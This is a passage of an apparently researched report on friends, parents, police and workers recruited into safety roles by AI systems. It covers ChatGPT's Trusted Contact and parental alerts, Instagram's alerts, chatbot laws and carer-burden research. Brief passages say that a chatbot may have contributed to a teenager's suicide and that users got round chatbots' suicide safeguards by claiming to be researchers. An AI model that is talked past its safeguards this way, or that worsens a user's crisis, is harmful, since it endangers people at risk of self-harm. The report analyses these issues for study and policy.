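# Burdens on bystanders recruited by AI systems into safety roles

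## Who is recruited, for what, and how the burden is measured

Many AI systems depend for their safety on people who neither built nor own them. For example, workers read abusive text so that models can learn to avoid it, and volunteer programmers check whether security flaws that models report are real. Researchers have mostly studied such people as family carers, emergency crews or content moderators, and the instruments for measuring the strain on them come from those older fields.

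The work can look ordinary. Since May 2026, adults who use ChatGPT have been able to name a friend or relative whom its maker, OpenAI, may message if the user seems to be in serious danger of self-harm. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the message gives a general reason and encourages the contact to check in, but includes none of the chat. The contact decides what to do next. In January 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis stalled in traffic around the new San Francisco mayor's inauguration party in Chinatown. Police officers unlocked them and drove them away by hand, as SFist's *Two Stalled Waymos Gummed Up Lurie's Chinatown Inauguration Party* (2025) reports.

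### Roles and routes

The friend and the officer are both *bystanders*, people who did not build the AI system and do not profit from it as its owner, but whose work its safety depends on. This definition is broader than everyday usage because it includes people who do the work for wages. Bystanders all lack control over the system's alarms, because the *builder*, the company that makes or runs the system, decides how readily it raises them and where they go.

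A bystander's task is a *safety role* if its purpose is to prevent harm, and there are three such roles. An *overseer* watches the system, or someone's use of it, while it runs. A *responder*, like the friend or the officer, acts on what the system reports or causes. A *verifier*, like the programmer with the reported flaw, checks what the system has produced. One person can hold several roles at once. For example, a parent who links a teenager's ChatGPT account to their own may watch how the teenager uses it, and will also be the one to respond to any alert.

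How people came into the role matters at least as much, because it determines what they agreed to and whether they can leave. A ChatGPT user nominates a trusted contact, who has a week to accept, can withdraw later, and is unpaid. Data workers, who label, rate or filter material used to train or check a model, take the role for pay and can leave it only by giving up that pay. Police officers, firefighters and teachers hold public jobs that existed before the AI system did. The new task is added to those jobs at public expense, and an officer can hardly decline it while a driverless car is blocking a street. Futurism reported that Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, complained at a public hearing that responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for Waymo's cars. Other people are given no choice at all. A volunteer who maintains free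 software agreed to look after the software, not to sort a stream of machine-written reports about it, and may be able to stop the reports only by abandoning the project.

These four routes (nomination, pay, public job, no choice) overlap. For example, a friend can refuse when a depressed person asks them to be a contact, but many would find that very hard.

### Work per alert and standing duty

An *alert* is a request, produced wholly or partly by software, for a person to look into a possible danger. The person has to read it, find out what caused it, respond, and perhaps write it up. This work grows with the number of alerts, and a *false alarm*, an alert about a danger that does not exist, can take as long to handle as a real one.

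Being on call is a burden separate from responding to alerts. Someone who might get an alert at any hour has to keep their phone on, stay within reach and keep part of their attention on it, even in a year when no alert comes. Halving the number of alerts would halve the work of responding but might not reduce the burden of being on call.

Researchers who study family care ran into this problem long ago. *Measuring the “Sandwich”*, a paper on the American Time Use Survey, treats "on call" time as a responsibility rather than an activity, though it can keep a carer out of paid work. The survey had a question about time with a young child "in your care" but no equivalent for adults, so it left much of this time uncounted. *The Challenges of Measuring Informal Care Time* (Urwin, Lau and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 27 studies. In one of them, on dementia, supervision made up 151 of the 299 hours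 of care that carers gave in a month. Rare and sudden dangers seem to be especially demanding to watch for. South African carers in *Hidden labour of caregiving for persons with epilepsy* described staying close by nearly all the time because seizures come without warning, and a carer quoted in *Caring for a friend or family member who has experienced suicidal behaviour* spoke of "red alert 24 hours a day".

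Research on employees may be a closer comparison for trusted contacts than research on full-time carers. *The Impact of on-Call Work for Partners’ Sleep* summarises evidence that on-call workers sleep worse even on nights without calls. These workers do not know whether a call will come or what it will require, and they worry about missing it. *Always available?* (Renk and Sutter, 2026) reviews 17 studies of people who stay reachable for work outside their hours. It reports more stress, burnout and conflict with family life, though less so where workers had control over their workload. It also cites an experiment in which feeling an urgent need to answer late-night messages raised stress before anyone had done any task.

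The laboratory evidence is less clear. In *Are Individuals with Low Trait Anxiety Better Suited to On-Call Work?*, Sprajcer, Jay and colleagues (2020) had 70 healthy young men sleep in a laboratory for one night when they knew nobody would call and two when they were on call, with the call coming only at the end of the night. Anxious people did not fare clearly worse on call than calm ones. In one of the three experiments, the men went to bed noticeably more anxious than in the other two, but they were just as anxious on the night off, so the researchers could not attribute this to being on call. Two on-call nights in a laboratory are also a poor approximation of waiting a year for news about a friend.

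An alert system might also reduce the standing duty by doing the watching itself. A parent who trusts the software may stop checking on a child at night, though this may not happen reliably. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Day-to-Day Care and Caregiver Vigilance*, McCann, Roberto and colleagues (2020) interviewed 30 rural carers of relatives with dementia. They found that outside services did not necessarily free carers from constant vigilance, because the carers typically then had to watch over the services. Those who did get respite usually got it in extreme situations, as when a violent husband moved temporarily into a care facility. Someone else had then taken over the whole responsibility, whereas an alert gives it to the person who receives the alert.

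### Questionnaires and hours

*Caregiver burden* is the strain that looking after someone puts on a carer's health, time, money and relationships. The usual measure is the Zarit Burden Interview, which goes back to a 1980 paper by Zarit, Reever and Bach-Peterson on the relatives of impaired elderly people. Researchers have since used it with many other carers, including parents of children with developmental problems. The form that Ireland's health service gives out, HSE's *The Zarit Burden Interview*, has 22 questions, which the carer answers on a scale from 0 ("never") to 4 ("nearly always"). A typical one is "Do you feel strained when you are around your relative?" Others concern lost privacy, worsening health, fear of the future and the feeling that one should be doing more. *Caregiver burden and the associated factors in the family caregivers* sorts the 22 questions into five areas: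 the relationship (6 questions), emotional well-being (7), social and family life (4), loss of control over one's life (4) and money (1).

The answers add up to a score between 0 and 88. The Irish form classes scores up to about 20 as little or no burden, from there to 40 as mild to moderate, 41 to 60 as moderate to severe, and 61 or more as severe. *Relation among Caregivers' Burden, Abuse and Behavioural Disorder in People with Dementia* counts everything below 46 as no burden, and *Care burden among Iranian family caregivers of patients with schizophrenia* has a single moderate band from 31 to 60. A carer who scores 45 therefore has moderate-to-severe burden, moderate burden or no burden, depending on which cutoffs are used. The short form has 12 questions and a maximum score of 48, and 17 already counts as high. Because the cutoffs and scales differ, the raw score and the version used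 are more informative than the label.

The Zarit interview has a bigger gap for people who receive alerts. All but a few of its questions assume the respondent is providing ongoing care to a relative, so a police officer could not sensibly fill it in. None of the questions is about broken sleep, being on call or hours spent, so a friend who gets two alerts a year and lies awake in between could score quite low.

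Trauma scales instead measure symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), a lasting reaction to a terrible event whose symptoms include intrusive memories, avoidance and constant alertness. Respondents to the National Center for PTSD's *PTSD Checklist for DSM-5* (PCL-5, 2013) rate how much each of 20 symptoms has bothered them in the past month, from 0 to 4. A total of about 31 to 33 or more out of 80 suggests probable PTSD, but this is a screening result, and a structured clinical interview remains the best way to diagnose it.

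Many bystanders learn of the traumatic event only second-hand, through a text, a picture or another person's account. Psychologists call the resulting symptoms *secondary traumatic stress*. *Vicarious trauma* is a related term for lasting psychological harm from repeated exposure to other people's suffering. On an ordinary PTSD scale, respondents may be reporting symptoms from something in their own past. The Secondary Traumatic Stress Scale addresses this by tying its instructions and eight of its 17 items to exposure through clients. *Validity, Reliability, and Factor Structure of the Secondary Traumatic Stress Scale-French Version* (Jacobs, Charmillot and colleagues, 2019) describes the scoring. Respondents rate each item from 1 to 5 for the past week. A total below 28 means little or no secondary stress, 38 to 43 means moderate stress, and about 49 or above means severe stress. The 220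 Swiss midwives in the study averaged about 32, which is mild.

The choice of scale can change how large the burden appears. In *Secondary Traumatic Stress of Interpreters Working in Psychotherapy*, 50.9% of the interpreters (29 people) screened positive for probable PTSD on the PCL-5, but only 17.4% (11 people) scored above the clinical cut-off on a scale for secondary stress. The sample was small, and some of the interpreters may well have had traumas of their own. Anyone who read only the larger figure would therefore attribute many symptoms to the job that it may not have caused.

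The third measure is time. For investigators and verifiers, the obvious unit is hours per report, the total time spent divided by the number of reports handled. Research on care gives reason for caution about treating this as more objective than a questionnaire. Urwin and colleagues describe one comparison in which carers' diaries showed between 2 and 20 hours a week more than the same carers recalled. In another study, correcting a diary for tasks done simultaneously cut recorded care time by 36%, from 546 to 349 minutes a week. Some researchers have to cap the totals because carers who count supervision can report more hours than there are in a week. Hours per report avoids this problem because it excludes the standing duty altogether.

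### The arithmetic of rare dangers

Most people a detector screens are in no danger, so even a good detector will produce mostly false alarms. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot has one million users, and 1 in 1,000 of them is at acute risk of suicide. Its detector catches 90% of the people at risk and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| Invented example | At acute risk | Not at acute risk | Total |
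|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

*Precision* is the share of alerts that are correct: 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%. There are roughly eleven false alarms for every correct alert. If each takes 20 minutes to look into, responders spend about four hours for every person they find in danger. In general terms:

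precision = (catch rate × base rate) ÷ (catch rate × base rate + false-flag rate × (1 − base rate))

The base rate in the formula is the share of people who are at risk, here 0.001. A detector that caught everyone at risk would raise precision only from 8% to 9%. Cutting the false-flag rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise precision to 47%, and so would using the same detector on a group in which 1 person in 100 is at risk.

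The accuracy assumed for the invented detector is generous by the standards of published research. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies and found that the algorithms caught 45% to 82% of cases and wrongly flagged 5% to 9% of other people. They concluded that the algorithms were too inaccurate for screening. A detector that performed like those in their cohort studies of self-harm (46% caught, 5% wrongly flagged) would produce 460 correct alerts and 49,950 false ones among the million users, a precision below 1%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to chatbots, because most of those algorithms predicted later hospital treatment or death, largely from health records, and a typed statement that someone intends to die tonight reveals far more than a medical file. A detector that reads chats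 could plausibly do much better, although the base rate would be the same.

The number of false alarms also depends on what counts as a correct alert. Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026), in *Suicide risk assessment*, modelled predictions of suicide among patients just discharged from psychiatric hospitals. They got about 77 false positives per correct prediction over a year, about 660 over a week and some 4,600 over a day. The same people are flagged in each case, but a patient who dies by suicide three months later counts as a false positive over the shorter periods. Haghish, Laeng and Czajkowski (2023), in *Are false positives in suicide classification models a risk group?*, argue that many wrongly flagged people may be better seen as "true alarms" because they may be at raised risk later. A friend who calls after a "false" alert may find someone who is not suicidal but is having an awful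 month, and most people would consider that call worthwhile.

An alert with low precision can still be useful. At 8%, acting on every alert is worthwhile if reaching one person in danger justifies about twelve checks, as it surely does when each check is a phone call. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* cites an economic study of American primary care in which safety planning and a telephone call were cost-effective at a precision of only 0.8% for suicide attempts. The same article warns of *alarm fatigue*, the tendency to stop reacting after too many false alarms. Economic evaluations also do not normally include the time of unpaid carers, as Urwin and colleagues note, so an intervention may seem cheap because other people's unpaid work is left out.

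### What a human review step changes

A builder can have people review the detector's alerts before they reach the responder. OpenAI has trained reviewers look at every case before it notifies a trusted contact, and aims to finish each review in under an hour. In the invented example, suppose the reviewers recognise 90% of the real cases the detector flags and reject 90% of the false ones. They then pass on 810 correct alerts and 999 false ones. Precision rises from 8% to about 45%, and contacts receive 1,809 messages instead of 10,890. However, the reviewers also reject 90 real cases, so the friends of those 90 people hear nothing, like the friends of the 100 people the detector missed.

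The total amount of work can also fall. If a contact needs an hour for each check and a reviewer needs five minutes for each conversation, the whole operation takes about 2,700 hours instead of 10,890. But the reviewers now do the *triage*, sorting alerts to decide which need action. They read all 10,890 flagged conversations, and they take on part of the standing duty, because someone has to be on shift at night to meet the one-hour target.

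It is uncertain whether reviewers can recognise 90% of the real cases. Teismann and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of how well clinicians predicted self-harm after patients left hospital, in which 70% of those who harmed themselves had been judged not at risk. Reviewers who missed real cases at that rate would stop 630 of the 900 correct alerts. Their task is probably easier than the clinicians', since much of it must consist of telling a real plea from a song lyric or a piece of fiction, but they have less evidence because they see a transcript and not the patient. They are also likely to be blamed when they wrongly dismiss a case. Madeleine Clare Elish named this position the "moral crumple zone", in which people answer for the failure of an automated system they had little control over.

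## Relatives and friends alerted by chatbots

When OpenAI's reviewers approve an alert, it goes to a friend or relative, who is usually untrained and may be asleep. OpenAI has published instructions for both users and their contacts in its Trusted Contact feature, so readers can follow the process from the first invitation to the phone call.

### From invitation to alert

An adult with a personal ChatGPT account can add a trusted contact in the settings by entering another adult's name, email address and, preferably, phone number. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, each account can have only one contact, who does not need to use ChatGPT. OpenAI recommends talking to the person first, and its *Adding and managing a trusted contact* suggests ways to start that conversation, but users can submit the form without having it. Some people will therefore first hear of the role from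 the invitation, after OpenAI already has their details.

The contact has a week to accept before the invitation expires. Refusing is fairly easy. OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact* explains that the user then receives a neutral notice that this person cannot take the role at the moment, which may happen for various reasons. The user cannot send another invitation to someone who has declined.

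Once the contact has accepted, software checks the user's conversations for signs of serious danger. OpenAI's launch announcement described the trigger as talk of self-harm, but its help pages now describe it as talk of suicide, which is narrower. If the software flags a conversation, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact and suggests how the user might approach the contact first. Reviewers read the conversation for this purpose only after the user has had that warning, which gives someone in crisis a chance to ask for help themselves or to stop typing.

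A small team of reviewers then decides whether to alert the contact, and OpenAI's target is a decision within an hour. If the reviewers see a serious concern, OpenAI messages the contact by email, text, WhatsApp or the app. OpenAI's sample message names the user, mentions a recent conversation about suicide that may be a serious safety concern, and links to advice on how to talk to the user. It also warns that the system may have misread the conversation and tells the contact, "You're not responsible for keeping them safe", which is meant kindly and probably also protects OpenAI.

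The user can remove the contact in the settings at any time, but a contact who has already accepted has to write to OpenAI's support staff to be removed. OpenAI warns that this can take up to a week, and an alert could presumably still arrive in that time. A link in each message that let the contact leave at once would fix this.

### What the contact has to do

OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* describes the role as checking in, listening and helping the person find more support, but its detailed advice is more demanding. The contact should find a private moment and begin with a general question. If they are worried, they should ask directly whether the person is thinking of ending their life, since research has found that asking does not increase suicidal thoughts. If the answer is yes, they should stay in the conversation and find out how urgent the danger is, including whether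 the person means to act today. They should not play the problem down or make the person feel guilty. They can offer to ring a helpline together, and they should finish by agreeing when to talk again, so one alert can lead to weeks of checking in.

The contact's task is hardest when the person does not want to talk. The contact should respect that if they believe the person can stay safe for now, but call emergency services if they believe the danger is immediate. Making that judgment means assessing suicide risk, which even clinicians were not good at in the meta-analysis that Teismann and colleagues cite.

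The contact also has much less information than a clinician would. OpenAI withholds the conversation to protect the user's privacy, so the contact cannot see ChatGPT's replies or tell whether the user typed one ambiguous sentence or described a plan for that evening. The sample message includes no location, so a contact who lives abroad may have to work out where the user is and which country's emergency number to call.

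The help page is the only training contacts receive, and they get little support after an alert. OpenAI's instructions describe no way for a contact to ask the reviewers a question, tell them the alert was mistaken, or learn whether the user has since written something worse. OpenAI tells contacts who need advice to try a helpline.

The contact also has no backup, because each account has only one. If reviewers approve an alert by three in the morning and the contact wakes at seven, the message has gone unread for four hours and nobody else has received it. OpenAI does not mention a reminder or a second attempt on its pages. It does tell users that a contact may be unavailable and that they should not rely on the feature alone, and it stresses that Trusted Contact is not an emergency service. These warnings are honest, but a message about a possible suicide is still urgent for the person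 who reads it.

### Alerts to parents

Trusted Contact extends an earlier system for parents. OpenAI launched that earlier system after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025, sued the company over ChatGPT's part in his death. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) explains that a parent and a teenager can link their accounts if either sends an invitation and the other accepts. If software then detects that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small team reviews the case and contacts the parent if it finds signs of acute distress. OpenAI concedes that some alerts will be false alarms, but argues that alerting a parent needlessly is better than staying silent.

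The parent's consent is less specific than the trusted contact's. Linking accounts also gives parents other controls, such as setting hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turning off image generation, and the alerts are on unless the parent opts out. A father who links the accounts to stop late-night use therefore also becomes the person OpenAI will text about a suicidal child. Most parents would surely want to know, and they are responsible for the child anyway, but agreeing to a set of controls is different from accepting an invitation that describes this one role.

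Instagram's alerts are cruder. According to Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026), Instagram notifies a parent when a teenager tries several times in quick succession to look up suicide or self-harm. The searches that count include phrases suggesting the teenager wants to hurt themselves, and the word "suicide" alone. Instagram blocks these searches and shows helplines instead, so the parent learns only about attempts. The alerts go only to parents who have signed up for Instagram's supervision tools. Ortutay (2026) reported that Meta announced them in February 2026, during two trials over harm to children. The alerts began in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and Meta had made them available worldwide by mid-August.

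Meta says that "a few" searches set off an alert but has not published the exact number. It chose a low threshold knowing that this would sometimes worry parents for no reason, but it acknowledges that too many needless alerts would make all of them less useful. It describes no human review. A teenager with a school assignment on suicide prevention could presumably trigger an alert. The parent does get a concrete fact to ask about, unlike a ChatGPT user's contact. Meta said in February that it was building similar alerts for teenagers' conversations with its AI, to follow later in 2026.

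| | Trusted Contact | ChatGPT parental alerts | Instagram parental alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | One adult of the user's choice | A parent with a linked account | A parent who uses supervision |
| How the recipient agrees | Accepts an invitation to this role | Links accounts and does not opt out | Signs up for supervision |
| Trigger | Talk of suicide that suggests serious danger | Signs of acute distress | Repeated searches about suicide or self-harm |
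| Human review before the alert | Yes | Yes | None described |

### No published results

Neither OpenAI nor Meta has published how many alerts it has sent, how many were false alarms, or what happened to the teenagers and adults the alerts were about. No recipient seems to have described the experience in public. It is therefore unknown whether these alerts have saved anyone or how much of a burden they have placed on recipients.

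An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that Trusted Contact had seen "good adoption" but did not say how many people had enrolled (*ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis*, 2026). When an NPR producer opened a new account to test the feature in September, it was not mentioned during sign-up. She asked about it in voice mode, and ChatGPT at first suggested that she might be thinking of another app. The feature did not yet work in voice mode, though OpenAI said it was working on this.

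The spokesperson added that ChatGPT may suggest setting up a contact when someone types about suicidal thoughts. That can come too late for a person who is in danger that night, because the contact can take up to a week to see and accept the invitation. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to every user before any emergency.

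Enrolment limits what the feature can do. If one user in 20 had named a contact, OpenAI would have nobody to alert for about 950 of every 1,000 users in acute danger, however good its software and reviewers were. Enrolment among people in danger could be higher or lower than average, since some will have set up a contact because they know their own history, and others will feel they have nobody to name. NPR estimates from OpenAI's data that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT, so even a small difference in enrolment would affect many people.

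New state laws will produce some data, but probably not about the relatives and friends whom chatbots alert. Lines for Life's *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens* describes an Oregon law that requires companies to report their crisis referrals to the state health authority. Davis Polk's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* explains that California will require companies to file annual reports, starting in July 2027, on how they respond to suicidal users. Helpline referrals differ from messages to a friend, and as these summaries describe the laws, a company could comply with either one without disclosing anything about the friend.

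### The arguments for and against

OpenAI's main argument, which is well supported, is that social connection protects people against suicide. In OpenAI's announcement, Arthur Evans, who heads the American Psychological Association, adds that it helps to pick a trusted person in advance. The case for choosing in advance is strong because a person in crisis may be unable to ask for help or may not see the point. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity, told NPR that people in her group's focus groups who had lived through suicidal thoughts or attempts wanted a way to name someone while they were thinking clearly. Because the user chooses the contact and the contact agrees to the role, an alert is also a much gentler intervention than an unannounced visit from the police.

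However, evidence that connection protects people does not show that an automated message creates connection. The participants in Whiteside's focus groups already belonged to peer support groups, so they had some practice at turning to others. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on everyone around them. They may be reluctant to burden a friend further, and a chatbot cannot work through that reluctance with them as a therapist would. Lockman still thought the feature could be one more opportunity for human support. For now, it seems reasonable to expect that the feature could help people who already have someone to turn to but would do little for those who do not.

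Critics have doubted the detection from the beginning. In Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT is getting parental controls after a teen died by suicide*, Annika Marie Schoene, an AI researcher, argued that language models are bad at recognising risk beyond a limited set of keywords. She and her colleague Cansu Canca had also found that users could get round several chatbots' safeguards by claiming to be asking for research. Schoene was speaking before the parental alerts launched in 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. OpenAI now says ChatGPT can recognise indirect warning signs that build up over time. Its reviewers can dismiss many false alarms, but they never see the conversations the software misses. A missed case would leave the user no worse off than without the feature, unless relatives had relaxed because no alert came, which may well happen in some families.

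Privacy is a more awkward problem, because people talk to chatbots about suicide partly because they believe nobody else will find out. Canca questioned whether any teenager would willingly use a chatbot that might report to their parents. If she is right, some will hide what they feel or move to another service, and the alerts will mostly reach parents whose children did not mind them knowing. OpenAI can reply that contacts never see the chat, and that adults choose the feature and get a warning each time. This answer works quite well for adults but less well for teenagers, who may have accepted the link because a parent insisted. The reviewers do read flagged conversations, so hiding the transcript from the contact keeps it only partly private.

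Sometimes the contact contributes to the user's distress. An alert about a teenager who is suicidal because of violence at home could make the violence worse, and a controlling partner could pressure a user into naming them as the contact. An adult user can replace a trusted contact in the settings without giving a reason, which works well as long as the user feels free to do it. A teenager can unlink their account from a parent's, but OpenAI then tells the parent. The best protection may be a reviewer who notices from the conversation that the user is afraid of the person about to receive the alert. OpenAI's public descriptions do not mention any rule for such cases.

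A contact may sleep through the message, or may call, hear that everything is fine, and believe it. If the user dies, the contact will know exactly when they were told. OpenAI responds that contacts can decline and that the alert includes a disclaimer of any responsibility for them. The disclaimer may help a little in advance, but it is unlikely to relieve the guilt of someone who keeps rereading the time the message arrived. Studies of people who support suicidal relatives give some idea of the extent of such guilt.

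Canca also objected more broadly that the parental alerts shift responsibility from the company to parents and users. She wanted OpenAI to fix the chatbot before building a system to report the harm it does. OpenAI would answer that it does both, since it trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for suicide instructions and to direct people to helplines, and describes Trusted Contact as one layer among several. In principle, a company can make its chatbot safer and also alert a user's friend. Canca's point has more force when the chatbot itself has made someone's state worse, because the friend then has to deal with harm the product contributed to, unpaid and without being shown what the chatbot said.

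### When the companies call the emergency services

A *welfare check* is a visit, usually by police, to find out whether a person is safe. Meta requests these visits for people at risk of suicide. In a letter to US senator Chuck Grassley, Meta (2026) wrote that it alerts first responders or emergency services whenever it thinks harm is imminent. It does so whether or not it has also filed a report with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of child exploitation. Meta says the centre had asked it to limit its suicide reports to the most urgent cases, so even professional recipients can get more reports than they can use.

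In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI said that it might refer imminent threats to other people to the police but was not referring self-harm cases, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. A month later, it was working out an exception for teenagers, for example when a life was in imminent danger and staff could not reach a parent. OpenAI has since stated its rule on violence more firmly in *Our commitment to community safety*, which says that the company notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

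Meta and OpenAI pass the work to different people. When Meta asks for a welfare check, an on-duty officer goes to the door at public expense and may find nobody in danger. When OpenAI alerts a trusted contact, the friend visits or phones and has to decide whether to involve the police. This is better for the user's privacy, and many people will find a friend's voice less frightening than an officer's. But the friend is making a decision that OpenAI declined to make, with less information than OpenAI's reviewers had. If the friend calls the police, officers make the same visit, only later and on the word of someone who has not seen the conversation.

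### Laws that require an alert

Most of the new American laws on companion chatbots do not require companies to notify relatives. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counted twelve states that enacted such laws in the first half of 2026. All twelve states require companies to refer suicidal users to crisis services such as 988, the national helpline. This sends the work to trained staff, although the user still has to make the call.

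California has gone further, but less far than its supporters suggest. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law, which bears Adam Raine's name and had OpenAI's support. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that companies would have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. In Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*, the bill's authors likewise list notice to a parent among its requirements. The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, gives companies a choice. When a company determines that there is a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, it must do at least one of two things:

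- notify the parent as soon as practicable, if the child's account is linked to a parent's and the notice would not risk serious harm to the child;
- give the child a quick way to connect directly with 988 or a similar helpline.

A company can therefore meet this duty with a helpline button, without notifying the parents. If it does notify a parent, it must tell the child, and children with linked accounts must know beforehand that this may happen. The exception for dangerous homes answers one of the objections to parental alerts, but a company can apply it only if it has some way of knowing about the danger. A separate clause requires the company to notify a parent, where practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed in connection with the conversations. An earlier, stricter version gave companies 12 hours to notify a linked parent of a substantial risk of harm,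 according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The final rules take effect in July 2027, and families can sue if a violation harms their child.

China's rules for services that offer ongoing emotional interaction, such as virtual companions, took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover adults (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). A provider that detects a life-threatening situation, including suicidal intent, must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The rules exempt work assistants and question-and-answer services, so a general-purpose chatbot may fall outside them.

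An earlier draft also required a human to take over the conversation when a user clearly raised self-harm. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum, cited by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), warned that a stranger suddenly appearing in a chat the user thought was private could make things worse. A call from an emergency contact could be a similar shock, though the user would at least know the caller. The contact may be just as surprised, since providers must collect the contact's details from the user at registration, and Latham & Watkins' summary mentions no step for getting the contact's agreement.

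## What is known about families who live with alerts

Many families already watch over a relative who could come to sudden harm, some with alarms. Research on carers of suicidal people, parents of children with diabetes and relatives of people with dementia gives some idea of what friends and parents alerted by chatbots can expect.

### Watching over a suicidal person

Maple, Wayland and colleagues (2021), in *Predictors of Caregiver Burden Among Carers of Suicide Attempt Survivors*, surveyed 435 Australian adults who were supporting someone after a suicide attempt or had done so in the past ten years. Their average score on the Zarit Burden Interview was 47.2, out of a maximum of 84 rather than the usual 88 because the researchers accidentally left out one question. That score is still in the band labelled moderate to severe on Ireland's form. On a separate scale of general distress, the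 average carer scored in the "high" range.

These averages probably overstate the strain on a typical carer. A mental health charity advertised the survey, nine in ten respondents were women, and people who are struggling have more reason to fill it in.

Burden was higher among carers who felt close to the person and had seen them often before the attempt. It was lower among those who felt confident about supporting the person, and more strongly associated with whether carers felt supported themselves. Only 19% of the carers felt adequately supported, while 55% felt they had little or no support. A one-off survey cannot show that support reduces burden, since carers with a lighter burden may feel better supported.

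Of the 19 studies in *Caring for a friend or family member who has experienced suicidal behaviour*, 13 describe carers who monitored the person closely. One mother would tiptoe into her daughter's room to check that the blankets were moving, then count the remaining pills. Some days she took all the pills to work in her purse. In *Words Left Unspoken*, a set of interviews from 2025, a wife kept written notes on her husband's moods.

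Parents who keep watch over a child often do so partly by phone. Every parent interviewed for *Dealing with the directive to restrict access to lethal means* (2025) described constant vigilance. They were afraid when their child did not answer a message or when the child rang. *Parents’ experiences of their adolescent child’s depression*, a 2026 review, describes parents who kept checking their phones at work and could not sleep. Parents like these may welcome an alert system, but it would also give them another reason to dread the phone.

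The numbers on distress are less consistent than the interviews. *Parents’ stress and distress in the face of their children’s self-injurious thoughts* (Cohen Ben Simon, Daches and Gvion, 2025) reviewed 25 quantitative studies of parents whose children had harmed themselves or thought about suicide. On general health questionnaires, 67% to 86% of parents met the criteria for psychological distress. In two studies that used one depression scale, more than half had clinically raised symptoms, but five studies that used another scale found only minimal to mild depression. In one sample, about 17% had moderate to severe insomnia. Findings were also mixed on whether parents were more distressed when the child's self-harm or suicidal thoughts were worse.

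One study in that review followed 118 parents after their child's emergency visit for suicide risk. Two weeks later, back at home without hospital staff, the parents had more anxiety, depression and trouble sleeping than on the day of the visit. The severity of the child's suicidal thoughts did not predict how the parents fared. A builder that measured only how fast it sent alerts would miss this later strain.

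Becoming involved in monitoring someone may itself raise anxiety. The same review describes a Swedish study of 49 parents in family therapy, in which mothers became less anxious and fathers became more anxious. The researchers suggested that the fathers had become more aware of the danger because they had taken on more of the care. The study had no control group, so this is only a plausible explanation. If it is right, an alert could make a previously unworried friend anxious even when the alert is correct and useful.

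Carers in several of the interview studies also blamed themselves for failing to prevent the suicidal behaviour, and parents felt this guilt most strongly. An American study of 1,854 families, also in Cohen Ben Simon and colleagues' review, found that carers of children who had attempted suicide reported more worry, guilt, and lost time and money than other carers, but not more anger or embarrassment.

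A carer who intervenes can damage their relationship with the person they care for, and a trusted contact who calls an ambulance takes the same risk. A student in *Caring for a friend or family member* told a suicidal friend's family how serious things were so that the friend could get hospital care. The student was then accused of betraying the friend's trust, but did not regret telling the family.

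Not everyone experiences supporting a suicidal person as a burden. *A Systematic Review of the Experiences and Support Needs of Informal Caregivers* (Lavers, Andriessen and Krysinska, 2022) cites a study in which 57% of those who had given support called it a burden. Young people who had supported a suicidal friend often felt "honoured" to be asked and thought the friendship was better for it. These peers are probably a closer match for trusted contacts than parents are. The young people also knew that they had to involve an adult once the danger became active, whereas an adult contact has no obvious next person to turn to. The review's evidence is fairly weak. Only four of its 21 studies have quantitative data, and the review rates three of those four as poor.

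### The Youth-Nominated Support Team trial

An American trial has tested something close to the idea behind Trusted Contact. Between 2002 and 2005, Cheryl King, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, and her colleagues enrolled 448 adolescents aged 13 to 17 from two psychiatric hospitals. All had attempted suicide or seriously considered it in the previous four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 225 to the usual treatment and 223 to the same treatment plus the Youth-Nominated Support Team programme, in which each adolescent named adults they wanted around them after leaving hospital.

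The adolescents named an average of 3.4 adults each, including relatives, teachers, coaches and youth leaders. According to the University of Michigan Depression Center, 656 adults took part, and three-quarters of the adolescents named a parent.

According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates such programmes, each adult attended a session of about an hour on their adolescent's difficulties and treatment plan, the warning signs of suicide, the emergency services available, and ways to talk to the adolescent. The psychologists, social workers and psychiatric nurses who ran the sessions had at least three years' experience and had to pass an exam on the programme first. They then telephoned every adult weekly for three months, making about 8,000 calls in all if no one missed any. The adults were meanwhile encouraged to be in touch with the adolescent every week, whether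 or not anything seemed wrong.

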